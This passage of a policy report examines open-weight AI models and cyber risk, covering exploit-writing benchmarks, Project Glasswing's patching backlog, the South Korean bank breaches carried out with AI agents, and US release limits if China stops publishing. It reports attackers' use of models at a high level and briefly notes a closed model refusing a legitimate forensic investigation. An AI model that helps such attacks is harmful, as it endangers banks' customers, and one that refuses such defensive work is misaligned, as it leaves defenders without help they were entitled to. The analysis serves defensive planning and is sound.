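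Amazon's results also suggest that an open model might be good enough for office work without being capable of a serious cyberattack. Muse Spark Open came within three points of Kimi K3.1 Pro on professional work but scored almost nothing on very long tasks, and a serious cyberattack can require a long chain of steps. Mozilla similarly finds that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. The professional-work test may exaggerate how similar the models are, though. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on it than Muse Spark Open, which suggests that the test no longer separates strong models well. None of the tests in Amazon's comparison measures hacking directly.

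The method works worst for programming. Software companies want an agent that can understand a large body of code, find the faults and test a repair on its own, and attackers want nearly the same abilities. A developer can leave out the specialised hacking exercises that Z.ai used, but attackers with enough money can add them after release. Customers may not accept a coding agent with a ceiling low enough to be safe.

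Floors also rise over time. Interconnects notes that once an open model can do a task cheaply, the most valuable work moves to harder tasks. A developer whose model replaces Qwen in customer support this year may lose those customers next year if a free Chinese model can handle the whole refund, from the first complaint to the bank transfer. To keep them, the developer would have to raise the floor towards the ceiling. Defenders also sometimes need the skills that the ceiling excludes, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

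An American developer can follow this plan for customer support, translation, summaries and much other office work, where buyers care more about price and control than about small differences in ability. For coding agents, it could release open models up to the level of Chinese models that are already public, if they stay under the absolute limits for the worst harms. It could sell anything stronger as a closed service, though some programmers will still choose Kimi.

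## Preparing defences before capable weights spread

While China's most capable models stay open, anyone who can download them will have access to some dangerous capabilities, whatever Western governments decide about exports, releases or purchasing. Governments can still reduce the harm people do with these capabilities. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation, meaning reducing the expected damage from a capability while taking as given that it exists and has spread.

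### Adaptation and the buffer

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Export controls and release limits act on the first two links, and adaptation acts on the rest. Their example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into letting him into its systems. The company has three kinds of response:

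- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by keeping the staff's contact details out of reach.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't rely on what he has stolen.

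Societies often adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI, but criminals can't do it yet. She argues that the first model with a given skill may need a world-class computing cluster, but costs fall, and a gaming computer can often run an equivalent a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep the skill from criminals for ever would therefore have to watch more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation,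 even though inspectors could look for enriched uranium.

Toner would therefore delay the spread of a capability for a limited time and use that time to prepare. Officials can gain more time by delaying open releases or by recognising a capability earlier. She doesn't promise that this will be enough, because defences may take too long, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

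### The buffer in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provides the first good test of these ideas.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that developers have fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws | 45 |
| 12–26 June | A US order cuts selected defenders off from Mythos 5 | 66–80 |
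| 28 August | Z.ai is due to publish GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 30 September | Break-ins at South Korean banks come to light | 176 |

The buffer between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights lasted about 143 days, or a little under five months, if the two models are equivalent. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, dates the announcement to 7 April, when Anthropic withheld the model from general sale. The end date is an estimate based on Z.ai's promise in mid-August to publish GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks. Blanco confirms that the weights had been public for more than a month by 6 October.

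Few defenders had all 143 days. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. Most other security teams had to wait for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sold it for three days in June before an export order halted sales until 1 July, 58 days before the Chinese weights were due. The order also kept selected defenders from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of the 143 days.

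### How much defenders fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Researchers conventionally wait about another 45 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch, which brings the total to about 59 days. A developer who heard about a flaw by 30 June could have completed this process before GLM-5.3 arrived.

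The same convention normally gives developers up to 90 days to produce a patch. A developer who needed all 90 days, plus 45 days for users to install the patch, would have had to hear about the flaw by 15 April, eight days after the announcement.

So 143 days should have been enough to fix most flaws, but only if reports went out early and developers acted on them at once, and often neither happened. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had reported about 530 of them. Experts had to check most findings before reporting them. Some maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The two-week average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, which would make patching look faster than it was.

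The backlog then grew. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, counted 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 fixes. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as the project approached five months, around the time the buffer ended. Garrity found that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger and developers had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes, and he couldn't reconcile the two figures. On either count, developers had fixed fewer than 2% of the findings Anthropic claimed.

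That doesn't mean the other 98% were dangerous. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports and confirmed one vulnerability. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in showing that finding them isn't enough, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

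The ledger also leaves out much of the repair work that companies did on their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could do this quickly because they owned the code and employed the people who maintained it. The buffer was long enough for organisations like these to fix a great deal, but too short for widely used open-source software that few people are paid to maintain.

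In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic refuses to release the details outsiders would need to judge its claims. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But Anthropic could let a government body such as CAISI check the findings confidentially.

Patching also has limits. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 has already built exploits from Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received. CrowdStrike (2026) found that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them, presumably counting only vulnerabilities that were exploited. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects the worst damage in industrial systems and connected devices, because organisations seldom patch equipment such as old security cameras and door controls. Defenders therefore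 need protections that work without a patch, such as a second login check, safer default settings and logs that reveal an intruder.

### The South Korean bank breaches

South Korean banks suffered a wave of attacks about a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due, and at least nine had reportedly been targeted by 9 October. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of them were its customers. The attacker probably got into Shinhan through a service for loan recruiters, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026).

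The best evidence about the tools comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October after the company found the attacker's servers. The attacker had left folders open to the internet, including records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The main tool was ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese engineer wrote for testing network security. Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) explains that ARTEX can automate the search for weaknesses and the planning of a route into a system. It has to connect to a separate AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

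In this case ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, in additional Claude Code sessions, according to CrowdStrike, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026).

That is good evidence that Chinese models played a part in the attacks, but not that the attacks depended on open weights. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells API access, which requires no download. A closed model sold the same way could have done the same work. The reports also don't show what GLM-5.3 contributed, or whether the attacks would have failed with only American models.

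The attacker's identity is uncertain too. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the person was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker asked Claude to write a CV, which listed an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong province. But *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and that police were still considering whether a group was responsible.

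The security company Deepwatch describes another campaign that combined Chinese and American products. Attackers with suspected links to the Chinese state went after targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan and Claude Code to carry out commands. Restricting only one country's models would still have left such attackers with one of the two tools.

The Korean case also shows officials running out of time. South Korea requires banks to keep their internal systems separate from outside networks. Regulators began discussing in June whether to relax this rule so that banks could use outside AI services to find weaknesses faster, and they were still considering it in October, after the breaches. The head of the Financial Services Commission told parliament that the response had been inadequate even in "some very basic areas". Relaxing the rule is risky because a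 connection to an outside service gives attackers another way in, but regulators could have tested the idea at a few banks over the summer.

### When Hugging Face needed an open model

Open models can help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in after a closed American model had refused. An investigator has to show a model malicious code and the attacker's commands, and a safety filter may not be able to tell this from a request for help with an attack. Running GLM-5.2 privately also kept the evidence, which could include passwords and customer data, inside the company.

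A closed model might also have helped if Hugging Face had arranged access in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, removes some safeguards for approved security professionals. A company that discovers a break-in can't wait for approval, so security teams should apply beforehand and also keep an open model ready on their own computers. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, even though GLM-5.3 later proved far better at writing exploits. That suggests defenders don't always need the most dangerous open model available.

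### Why biology needs a longer start

Copying a finished software patch costs almost nothing, but most defences against biological attack are physical and must be manufactured, stored and delivered. Toner lists several possible measures, though she stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert.

One defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect weapons research through a cloud service. Screening still works in that case because the user still needs physical DNA. But a customer refused by one supplier can try another, so governments need nearly every supplier to take part, including those abroad.

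Vaccines take longer. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first emergency approvals. A buffer of 143 days would have ended less than halfway through that period. Manufacturing and distribution then took many more months. Toner therefore suggests investing in treatments that work against many viruses and in factories that can quickly increase production.

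Stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment are simpler, but governments have to buy the equipment in advance, store it near the people who will need it, and replace it when it expires. Disease monitoring needs laboratories, trained staff and a way to share results between hospitals. Nobody can build either in the few months between the release of a closed model and the release of its open equivalent.

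Toner judged in 2025 that AI developers could clearly foresee models helping novices make known pathogens, and she thought work on defences should start then. A government that waits until an open model has this ability will start more than a year late. Officials should fund biological defences according to how severe an attack could be and how long the defences take to build, whatever the latest estimate of the lag.

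### Whether wide access helps defenders more

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. The argument has some merit, because Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, while many thousands maintain or depend on vulnerable software.

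Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the release gave both sides of the debate over open models evidence to cite. It also contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the companies' strongest hacking models.

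Much of this disagreement depends on which part of the work slows each side down. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it and writes an exploit, but a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Giving everyone a model that finds more flaws helps both sides if finding them is the difficult part, but it helps attackers sooner if the difficult part is fixing them.

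Glasswing is evidence that fixing flaws is now the difficult part, at least for open-source software. Anthropic expects models like Mythos eventually to make software much safer, because developers will catch flaws before release, but it warns of a dangerous period until that happens. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said of the Korean breaches that AI had let a single attacker go after many organisations in a very short time.

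Some evidence also favours defenders. The 2,100 patches by Anthropic's customers show that ordinary models can speed up repairs as well as searches for flaws. And no surge in attacks followed GLM-5.3's release. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. CrowdStrike reported the model's role in the Korean campaign the next day, but this only partly weakens his point, because the attackers used GLM-5.3 only to supplement DeepSeek. One month is also too short to judge. Many victims discover a break-in late, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

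For now, wide access to a new hacking capability probably helps attackers before it helps defenders. This is a reason to give defenders a head start of several months before the weights become public, and to include far more defenders than Glasswing did. The argument doesn't extend to keeping older open models from defenders, since attackers already have them.

### A procedure for using the next buffer

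Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, and carrying it out while measuring whether it works. The experience of 2026 suggests a more detailed version for hacking:

1. **Detect the capability.** CAISI and UK AISI should test the best closed models before release, with safeguards off. The clock starts on the day a model first shows a new dangerous skill, even if the public hasn't heard of it.
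2. **Estimate the lag.** Officials should plan around the short end of the range. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only four months earlier, so a plan that takes six months would be too slow.
3. **Give defenders early access.** The first group should include maintainers of widely used software, hospitals, utilities and small security companies, in allied countries too. Incident responders should have approved accounts before they need them.
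4. **Fund fixes by exposure.** Money should go first to flaws that leave the most important systems open to attack, even if other flaws have a worse severity grade.
5. **Check completion.** Inspectors should count the systems that have installed the fix. The number of flaws found doesn't tell them whether anyone is safer.

A hypothetical example shows why exposure matters. A "critical" flaw affects 400 systems, 40 of which attackers can reach from the internet. A "high" flaw affects 20,000 systems, 6,000 of which they can reach. If each flaw takes ten days to fix, fixing the "high" flaw first protects 150 times as many exposed systems in the first ten days. If 5,100 of those 6,000 systems have installed the fix by the time the open model arrives, the remaining 900 need some other protection, such as being disconnected from the internet.

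Much of the money should go to maintainers and the experts who check reports, because Glasswing did not have enough of their time. Governments could also pay engineers to help small hospitals and water companies install updates.

Several signs would show that the process is failing:

- **Reports outpace fixes.** Between the Cloud Security Alliance's count and Garrity's, the number of reported flaws grew by at least 700. Developers fixed another 105 according to the ledger, or 324 according to the dashboard.
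- **Defenders can't use the best tools.** The June export order and the refusal at Hugging Face both had this effect.
- **Decisions arrive after the weights.** South Korea's network rule is an example.
- **Old flaws still work.** If criminals keep breaking in through flaws that developers fixed months ago, users aren't installing the patches.

### If Chinese developers stop publishing

All the work on existing flaws would still be needed if China's most capable models were closed. People who already have GLM-5.3 could keep using it, and criminals could also misuse closed models, as the Korean attacker's apparent use of a reseller suggests.

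If China's most capable models close, new capabilities would probably spread more slowly. Defenders would then have time for projects that take more than five months, such as replacing cameras and industrial controls that nobody can patch. But small security teams would have no new Chinese models to run on their own computers, and would depend more on American open models and on approved access to closed ones. Approved access would need to be quicker and more reliable than it was in 2026.

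Officials could then relax the deadlines for future hacking threats, but only after tests showed that the gap between closed and open models was growing. They shouldn't relax the deadlines for biological threats, because even a buffer twice as long as the one in 2026 would be shorter than the time it took to get the first COVID-19 vaccines approved.

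## Deciding on US release limits if China's frontier closes

Opponents of limits on publishing American weights often argue that Chinese developers will publish equivalent models anyway. This is largely true while China's most capable models stay open. If those models closed, the argument would no longer hold for the newest ones, and a US limit could keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for months.

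### The argument about ceding ground

Opponents say that limits would cede ground to China. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Chinese developers will publish an equivalent of any model that a US limit holds back.
2. The limit therefore prevents no misuse.
3. It also hands users and influence to China.
4. The United States should reject a policy that has costs and no benefits.

People were making this argument before DeepSeek released R1. In November 2024, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act after reports that Chinese researchers linked to the army had used Meta's Llama. The bill could in effect have stopped American developers from publishing weights. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* opposed such restrictions. Shortly before President Trump returned to office, Ben Brooks and Michelle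 Fang warned in The Hill's *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy* that restricting open models would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill".

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would steer users worldwide towards Chinese models. Rostoum, in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, adds that the United States can't hold back open models from its own laboratories and then blame distillation for losing competitiveness.

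Users have already moved to Chinese open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 these models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and that in 2026 they had about 61% of the usage among its top models. No US law limited open releases in that period. Chinese developers gained those users because their models were good and cheap, and because most leading American companies chose to keep their best models closed. This shift shows what can happen when American companies don't supply open models, whether or not a law is the reason.

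Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the idea that American rules give China an advantage, because China already requires developers to pass a security assessment before offering an AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that China regulates AI, but it doesn't rebut the claim that Chinese developers will publish equivalent models, since Moonshot and Z.ai published Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 while those rules were in force.

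R Street's *Model Panic* concludes that a capability will spread even if a government restricts the model that has it. It reports that two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software. If that's right, a US limit would achieve little even if China published nothing.

The evidence for that is weaker than R Street suggests. Anthropic had already announced flaws in that software, so anyone who searched it afterwards knew there was something to find. Running models in parallel would presumably help a newer model too, so the gap between old and new might remain. Still, testers should compare an American model with both the best single public model and the best system that people can build from public models.

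### How closure changes the argument

If Beijing barred the publication of all new flagship weights, Chinese developers would publish no equivalent of the next frontier model, and the argument would no longer hold for that model. It would still hold for any American model no more capable than the Chinese ones already published.

If China stopped releasing its most capable models openly, a US limit on releasing stronger models could prevent some misuse, because criminals would have to wait until the weights leaked or a developer in another country published something similar.

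The claim about losing users would also become weaker. A company in Brazil that couldn't download a new American model couldn't download a new Chinese one either. It could keep an old Chinese model, pay for a closed model from either country, or try an open one from somewhere else, and only some of those choices would help China. The company itself would be hurt most, because it might have to use an older model if it needed to run one on its own computers.

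Closure would make a limit more effective, but officials would still need evidence that the American model was dangerous before imposing one. Withholding a model that can't do serious harm deprives users of it without protecting anyone.

### Who would lead open supply

Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. As long as that lead lasts, a US limit on general ability causes little delay.

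If Chinese developers published no more weights after today, a limit on general ability would still delay nothing until an American open model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score around 1 September 2026, and Amazon published Ergo 175 days after closed models had reached Ergo's score. If the next American open model has the same lag, it will match Kimi K3.1 Pro around 23 February 2027.

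From that point, each better American open model would probably be the best open model in the world, unless a developer in another country overtook it. A US release limit would then start to keep from the public something that nobody else offered. The United States was in this position in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that July, was only 71 days behind the best closed models, and no Chinese open model overtook the American ones until December.

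Release limits would start to bind at different times for different kinds of harm. If an American company published a model that was better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits but worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall, a limit on hacking ability would bind before a limit on general ability. Officials need to know which American model would take the lead in each dangerous skill, and when.

American companies might also choose to publish less. Lambert notes that Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3, requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to the model. Without new Chinese models to compete with, Meta and Amazon could raise their charges, or they could keep their best models closed, in which case a legal limit on releasing those models would have no effect.

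### How much delay a limit might buy

A US release limit delays open access to a capability only until any other source openly releases an equivalent model. If Chinese developers stop openly releasing their frontier models, they will no longer be one of those sources, but several others will remain.

The dates and probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose Chinese developers stop publishing flagship weights on 1 January 2027. An American company has a model that is much better at hacking than any public model. The company would have published it on 1 June 2027, but a US limit prevents the release.

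| Where the first open equivalent comes from | Date | Delay | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone trains an old Chinese model further | 1 August 2027 | 2 months | 15% |
| A thief leaks a closed model's weights | 1 October 2027 | 4 months | 10% |
| A foreign developer distils a closed model and publishes the result | 1 December 2027 | 6 months | 35% |
| A foreign developer trains an equivalent without distillation | 1 June 2028 | 12 months | 40% |

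The probability-weighted average delay is 7.6 months. But there is a 25% chance that the delay lasts four months or less, so defenders couldn't count on the full average.

Now suppose China's frontier had stayed open, with a 60% chance of a Chinese equivalent before 1 June and a 40% chance of one on 1 August. The expected delay would be only 0.8 months. In this example, closure makes the expected delay from the same US limit more than nine times as long.

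A foreign developer could distill a closed Chinese model, or the American model itself if the company sold access to it. Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring a developer to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If companies could stop distillation altogether, and that 35% moved to the last row, the expected delay would rise from 7.6 to 9.7 months.

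Chinese weights, like American ones, could leak. A closed Chinese model that runs only on its developer's servers would be hard to steal, but if Beijing let many Chinese companies and agencies hold copies, thieves would have more places to steal it from.

### What could still undercut a limit

People would keep using and improving the Chinese weights that are already public. Just Security reports that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Cursor, Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey all moved from American closed models to Chinese open ones within six months, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese commentary on how these models are spreading abroad.

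Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* predicts that products like these will keep working if Chinese releases stop, but will fall behind. Start-ups use each new Chinese model as a stronger base, to train smaller models, and to generate training data. The prediction is probably right about general ability, where a new base model makes a large difference.

It is less reassuring about particular dangerous skills. Later training alone made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, and a well-funded group might do something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro years after Moonshot stopped publishing. Officials could at least measure this risk by having a laboratory train the best public Chinese weights in the relevant skill and compare the result with the American model. If the old model catches up after a few weeks of training, a limit on the new one would achieve little.

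China's cheap online services would also remain, because Beijing's proposed controls don't cover them. They would gain some customers among businesses that couldn't get new American weights. But they would be a poor substitute for businesses that want to own their models. Wang quotes Thomson Reuters' head of technology, who compares using someone else's model to renting a house and training your own to buying one.

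Chinese companies may also struggle to serve everyone. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much AI computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang.

Those services could also weaken the case for a limit, because a criminal who can buy access to a capable Chinese model, perhaps through a reseller, may not need to download an American one. Webster quotes the British and American finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. Washington can test those services but can't make them safer, so how much misuse a US limit prevented would depend partly on how well Chinese companies policed their customers.

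R Street objects for a different reason, arguing that closure would be a reason to publish more. If both governments restrict access to their best closed models, American open models could become the only strong ones that neither government can switch off. Many countries would want such a model, and the United States could win the users China had left without a supplier.

It could win most of them without publishing anything especially dangerous. A model for customer support or translation doesn't need to write browser exploits, so a limit on that skill would leave most of the market open to American companies. The exception is programming, where customers want many of the abilities that attackers want. Even there, a delay of several months would hurt American companies less after closure than it does now, because no Chinese developer would be publishing a better coding model in the meantime.

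Chinese developers could also start publishing again. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the October draft as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply whenever it likes, and a government with that power can usually restore the supply too. MOFCOM says it will remove technologies from its control list once they are no longer advanced, so developers might openly release a closed Chinese model a year or two late. In the invented example, a one-in-four chance that a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent on 1 September 2027 would lower the expected delay from 7.6 to about 6.4 months.

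China might reopen its frontier, which is a reason to make any US limit easy to lift and also slightly favours waiting to publish. If the United States holds back a model, the American company can publish it the day after China reopens, although it will have lost some customers, but nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

Finally, a government might worry more about a secret Chinese model than about a public one, as Amodei does. Limiting American publication does almost nothing about a secret model. American officials would have to rely on intelligence, and on chip controls to slow its training.

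### Why China closed its models

The US response should depend on whether Chinese models were closed for safety, for profit or to give the Chinese state an advantage. The motives could be mixed, and US officials may have to act before they know which matters most.

If China closed its models for safety reasons, Washington would learn something about the danger of releasing such models openly. Webster thinks an alarming demonstration with a biological agent, or a cyber disaster blamed on a Chinese model, could persuade Chinese leaders to act. He compares the damage to China's reputation with the recriminations over Covid. He also reports that some Chinese experts think American laboratories, being ahead, will probably run into the worst problems first, which would give Beijing time to block its own releases.

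If China did close its most capable models for safety reasons, officials would probably name the danger, and the order would cover models that shared it. The United States should then test its own models for the same danger before anyone published them. A US limit would be most useful in this case, because Chinese officials would have their own reason to keep the dangerous capability from spreading. If Americans kept publishing such models, those officials could say that Chinese restraint was pointless.

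If a Chinese company closed its models for profit, that would give Washington no new evidence that the models are dangerous. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese developers could start charging cloud companies to host their models. Moonshot and Alibaba have already moved in that direction. Closing completely is harder for a company like Moonshot, which lacks the chips to serve every customer itself. If it obtained many more chips, it would have less reason to keep its models open.

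If Chinese companies closed their models for commercial reasons, they would probably do so one at a time, and the closure might not last, because a smaller rival could win attention by releasing open models again. A US limit on open releases could then suddenly become pointless. A Chinese company's decision to charge for a model is also no reason to stop an American company such as Amazon from giving one away. The US would do better to treat the closure as a commercial opportunity for American open models and judge each model's danger as before.

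There are already signs that Beijing sees AI as a national asset. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that worry about American models such as Mythos has strengthened China's efforts to protect its own. Rong gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026.

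If Beijing closed models for state advantage, Chinese companies and agencies might still get the weights while foreigners didn't. Beijing could also share them with friendly countries. China's commerce ministry promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body with 29 founding countries. The models would then be closed to Americans but stored on servers in many places, which would make a leak more likely.

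State-advantage closure revives the worry behind the ENFORCE Act that China could keep its own weights secret while its army and laboratories used whatever Americans published. That would be a reason to hold back an American model with unusual military value, but a weak reason to restrict ordinary open models, because Chinese developers could probably build close equivalents for their own government within months. Restricting them would also leave countries that Beijing had cut off without a good open supplier, just when the United States had a chance to win them over.

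Beijing would also lose some benefits by closing China's models. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power, because developers elsewhere improve the models for free. Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for and spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. These benefits make a complete closure for state advantage less likely, though they wouldn't prevent one if leaders thought a particular model was important enough.

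### If China withholds only dangerous skills

Beijing could also allow most releases to continue and stop only those with particular abilities. MOFCOM's draft already suggests this approach by singling out hacking technology. The scholar Huang Li has proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, which also includes any model whose parameters could help find weaknesses in computer systems.

Under a partial closure like this, the argument about ceding ground would apply to general ability but not to hacking. Moonshot might publish a model that was better than Ergo at office work and programming but had no special training in writing exploits. A US limit on general ability would still drive users to Moonshot without preventing anything, while a limit on exploit-writing could delay a real danger.

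The gap might not last as long as under full closure. An attacker with money and skill could take the new Chinese model, which would be a better base than the old ones, and add the missing training. Filtering dangerous biological material out of the original training data might protect for longer, because the attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model. Webster mentions this filtering as one reason Chinese officials might decide they don't need to ban open releases.

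A partial closure could be hard to recognise. Kimi K3 scored well below GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, although Moonshot was under no known order to hold anything back, so a low hacking score from one new model would be weak evidence of closure. Stronger evidence would be several Chinese developers publishing models that were better overall than GLM-5.3 but no better at hacking, particularly if they sold more dangerous versions through restricted services.

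### Matching a limit to the evidence

A government that decides to act after closure has several kinds of limit to choose from, and they need different amounts of evidence.

| Limit | What the company must do | Evidence that would justify it | When it should end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Let an outside laboratory test the model with its safeguards removed | The model could become the best open one at causing a serious harm | When the tests are complete |
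| Delay | Keep the weights private for a fixed period while defenders prepare | Tests find a new dangerous skill, and defenders can use the time | On a set date, or when an equivalent becomes public |
| Staged access | Give the weights only to verified users | Those users need their own copy and can protect it | When wider release becomes safe, or the weights leak |
| Prohibition above a threshold | Keep the weights private | Tests show major help with mass killing, and defences would take years | When defences have improved enough |

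Testing needs the least justification because it commits the government to nothing else. Amodei wants it to be mandatory but would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. R Street prefers voluntary federal guidelines. While China's frontier is open, a test may find a danger that the public can already download in a Chinese model. If it closes, test results could change what happens. That would make a voluntary system riskier, because the company with the most to hide would have the most reason to opt out.

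In an open letter that Microsoft published in July, technology companies call for protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but open weights can't be recalled, so officials who waited for a real attack would be acting after the model had spread. A careful test showing that a model can carry out such an attack should be enough evidence to delay its release, even if nobody has been hurt.

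A government also needs evidence that defenders will use a delay. At Project Glasswing's average pace, patching a serious flaw and giving users time to install the fix took about 59 days, but a slow developer could need 135. In the invented example, there is a one-in-four chance that an open equivalent arrives within 122 days. A government could reasonably plan on the 59-day process, but it would need other protections for systems with slow developers. If defenders had no money or staff to act on reports of flaws, a delay would only postpone the attacks.

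Staged access suits users with a good reason to hold the weights, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server or a laboratory that studies safeguards. It becomes less secure as more users receive copies. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten holders and about 40% with fifty. A developer should offer most customers a closed service and reserve copies for the few who can't use one.

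A ban requires the strongest evidence, and biological weapons are the most likely reason for one. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defences would take years even if everything went well, so a delay of 7.6 months wouldn't be enough. But this is a forecast, so officials should have laboratory test results before they impose a ban. The tests should compare people who use the model with people who have only existing models and tools, and an independent group should repeat them.

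If Chinese developers later published a model with the same ability, officials should end a delay on releasing a model with a hacking skill, but keep a ban on releasing one that could help kill very large numbers of people.

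## Seeking limits that China also accepts

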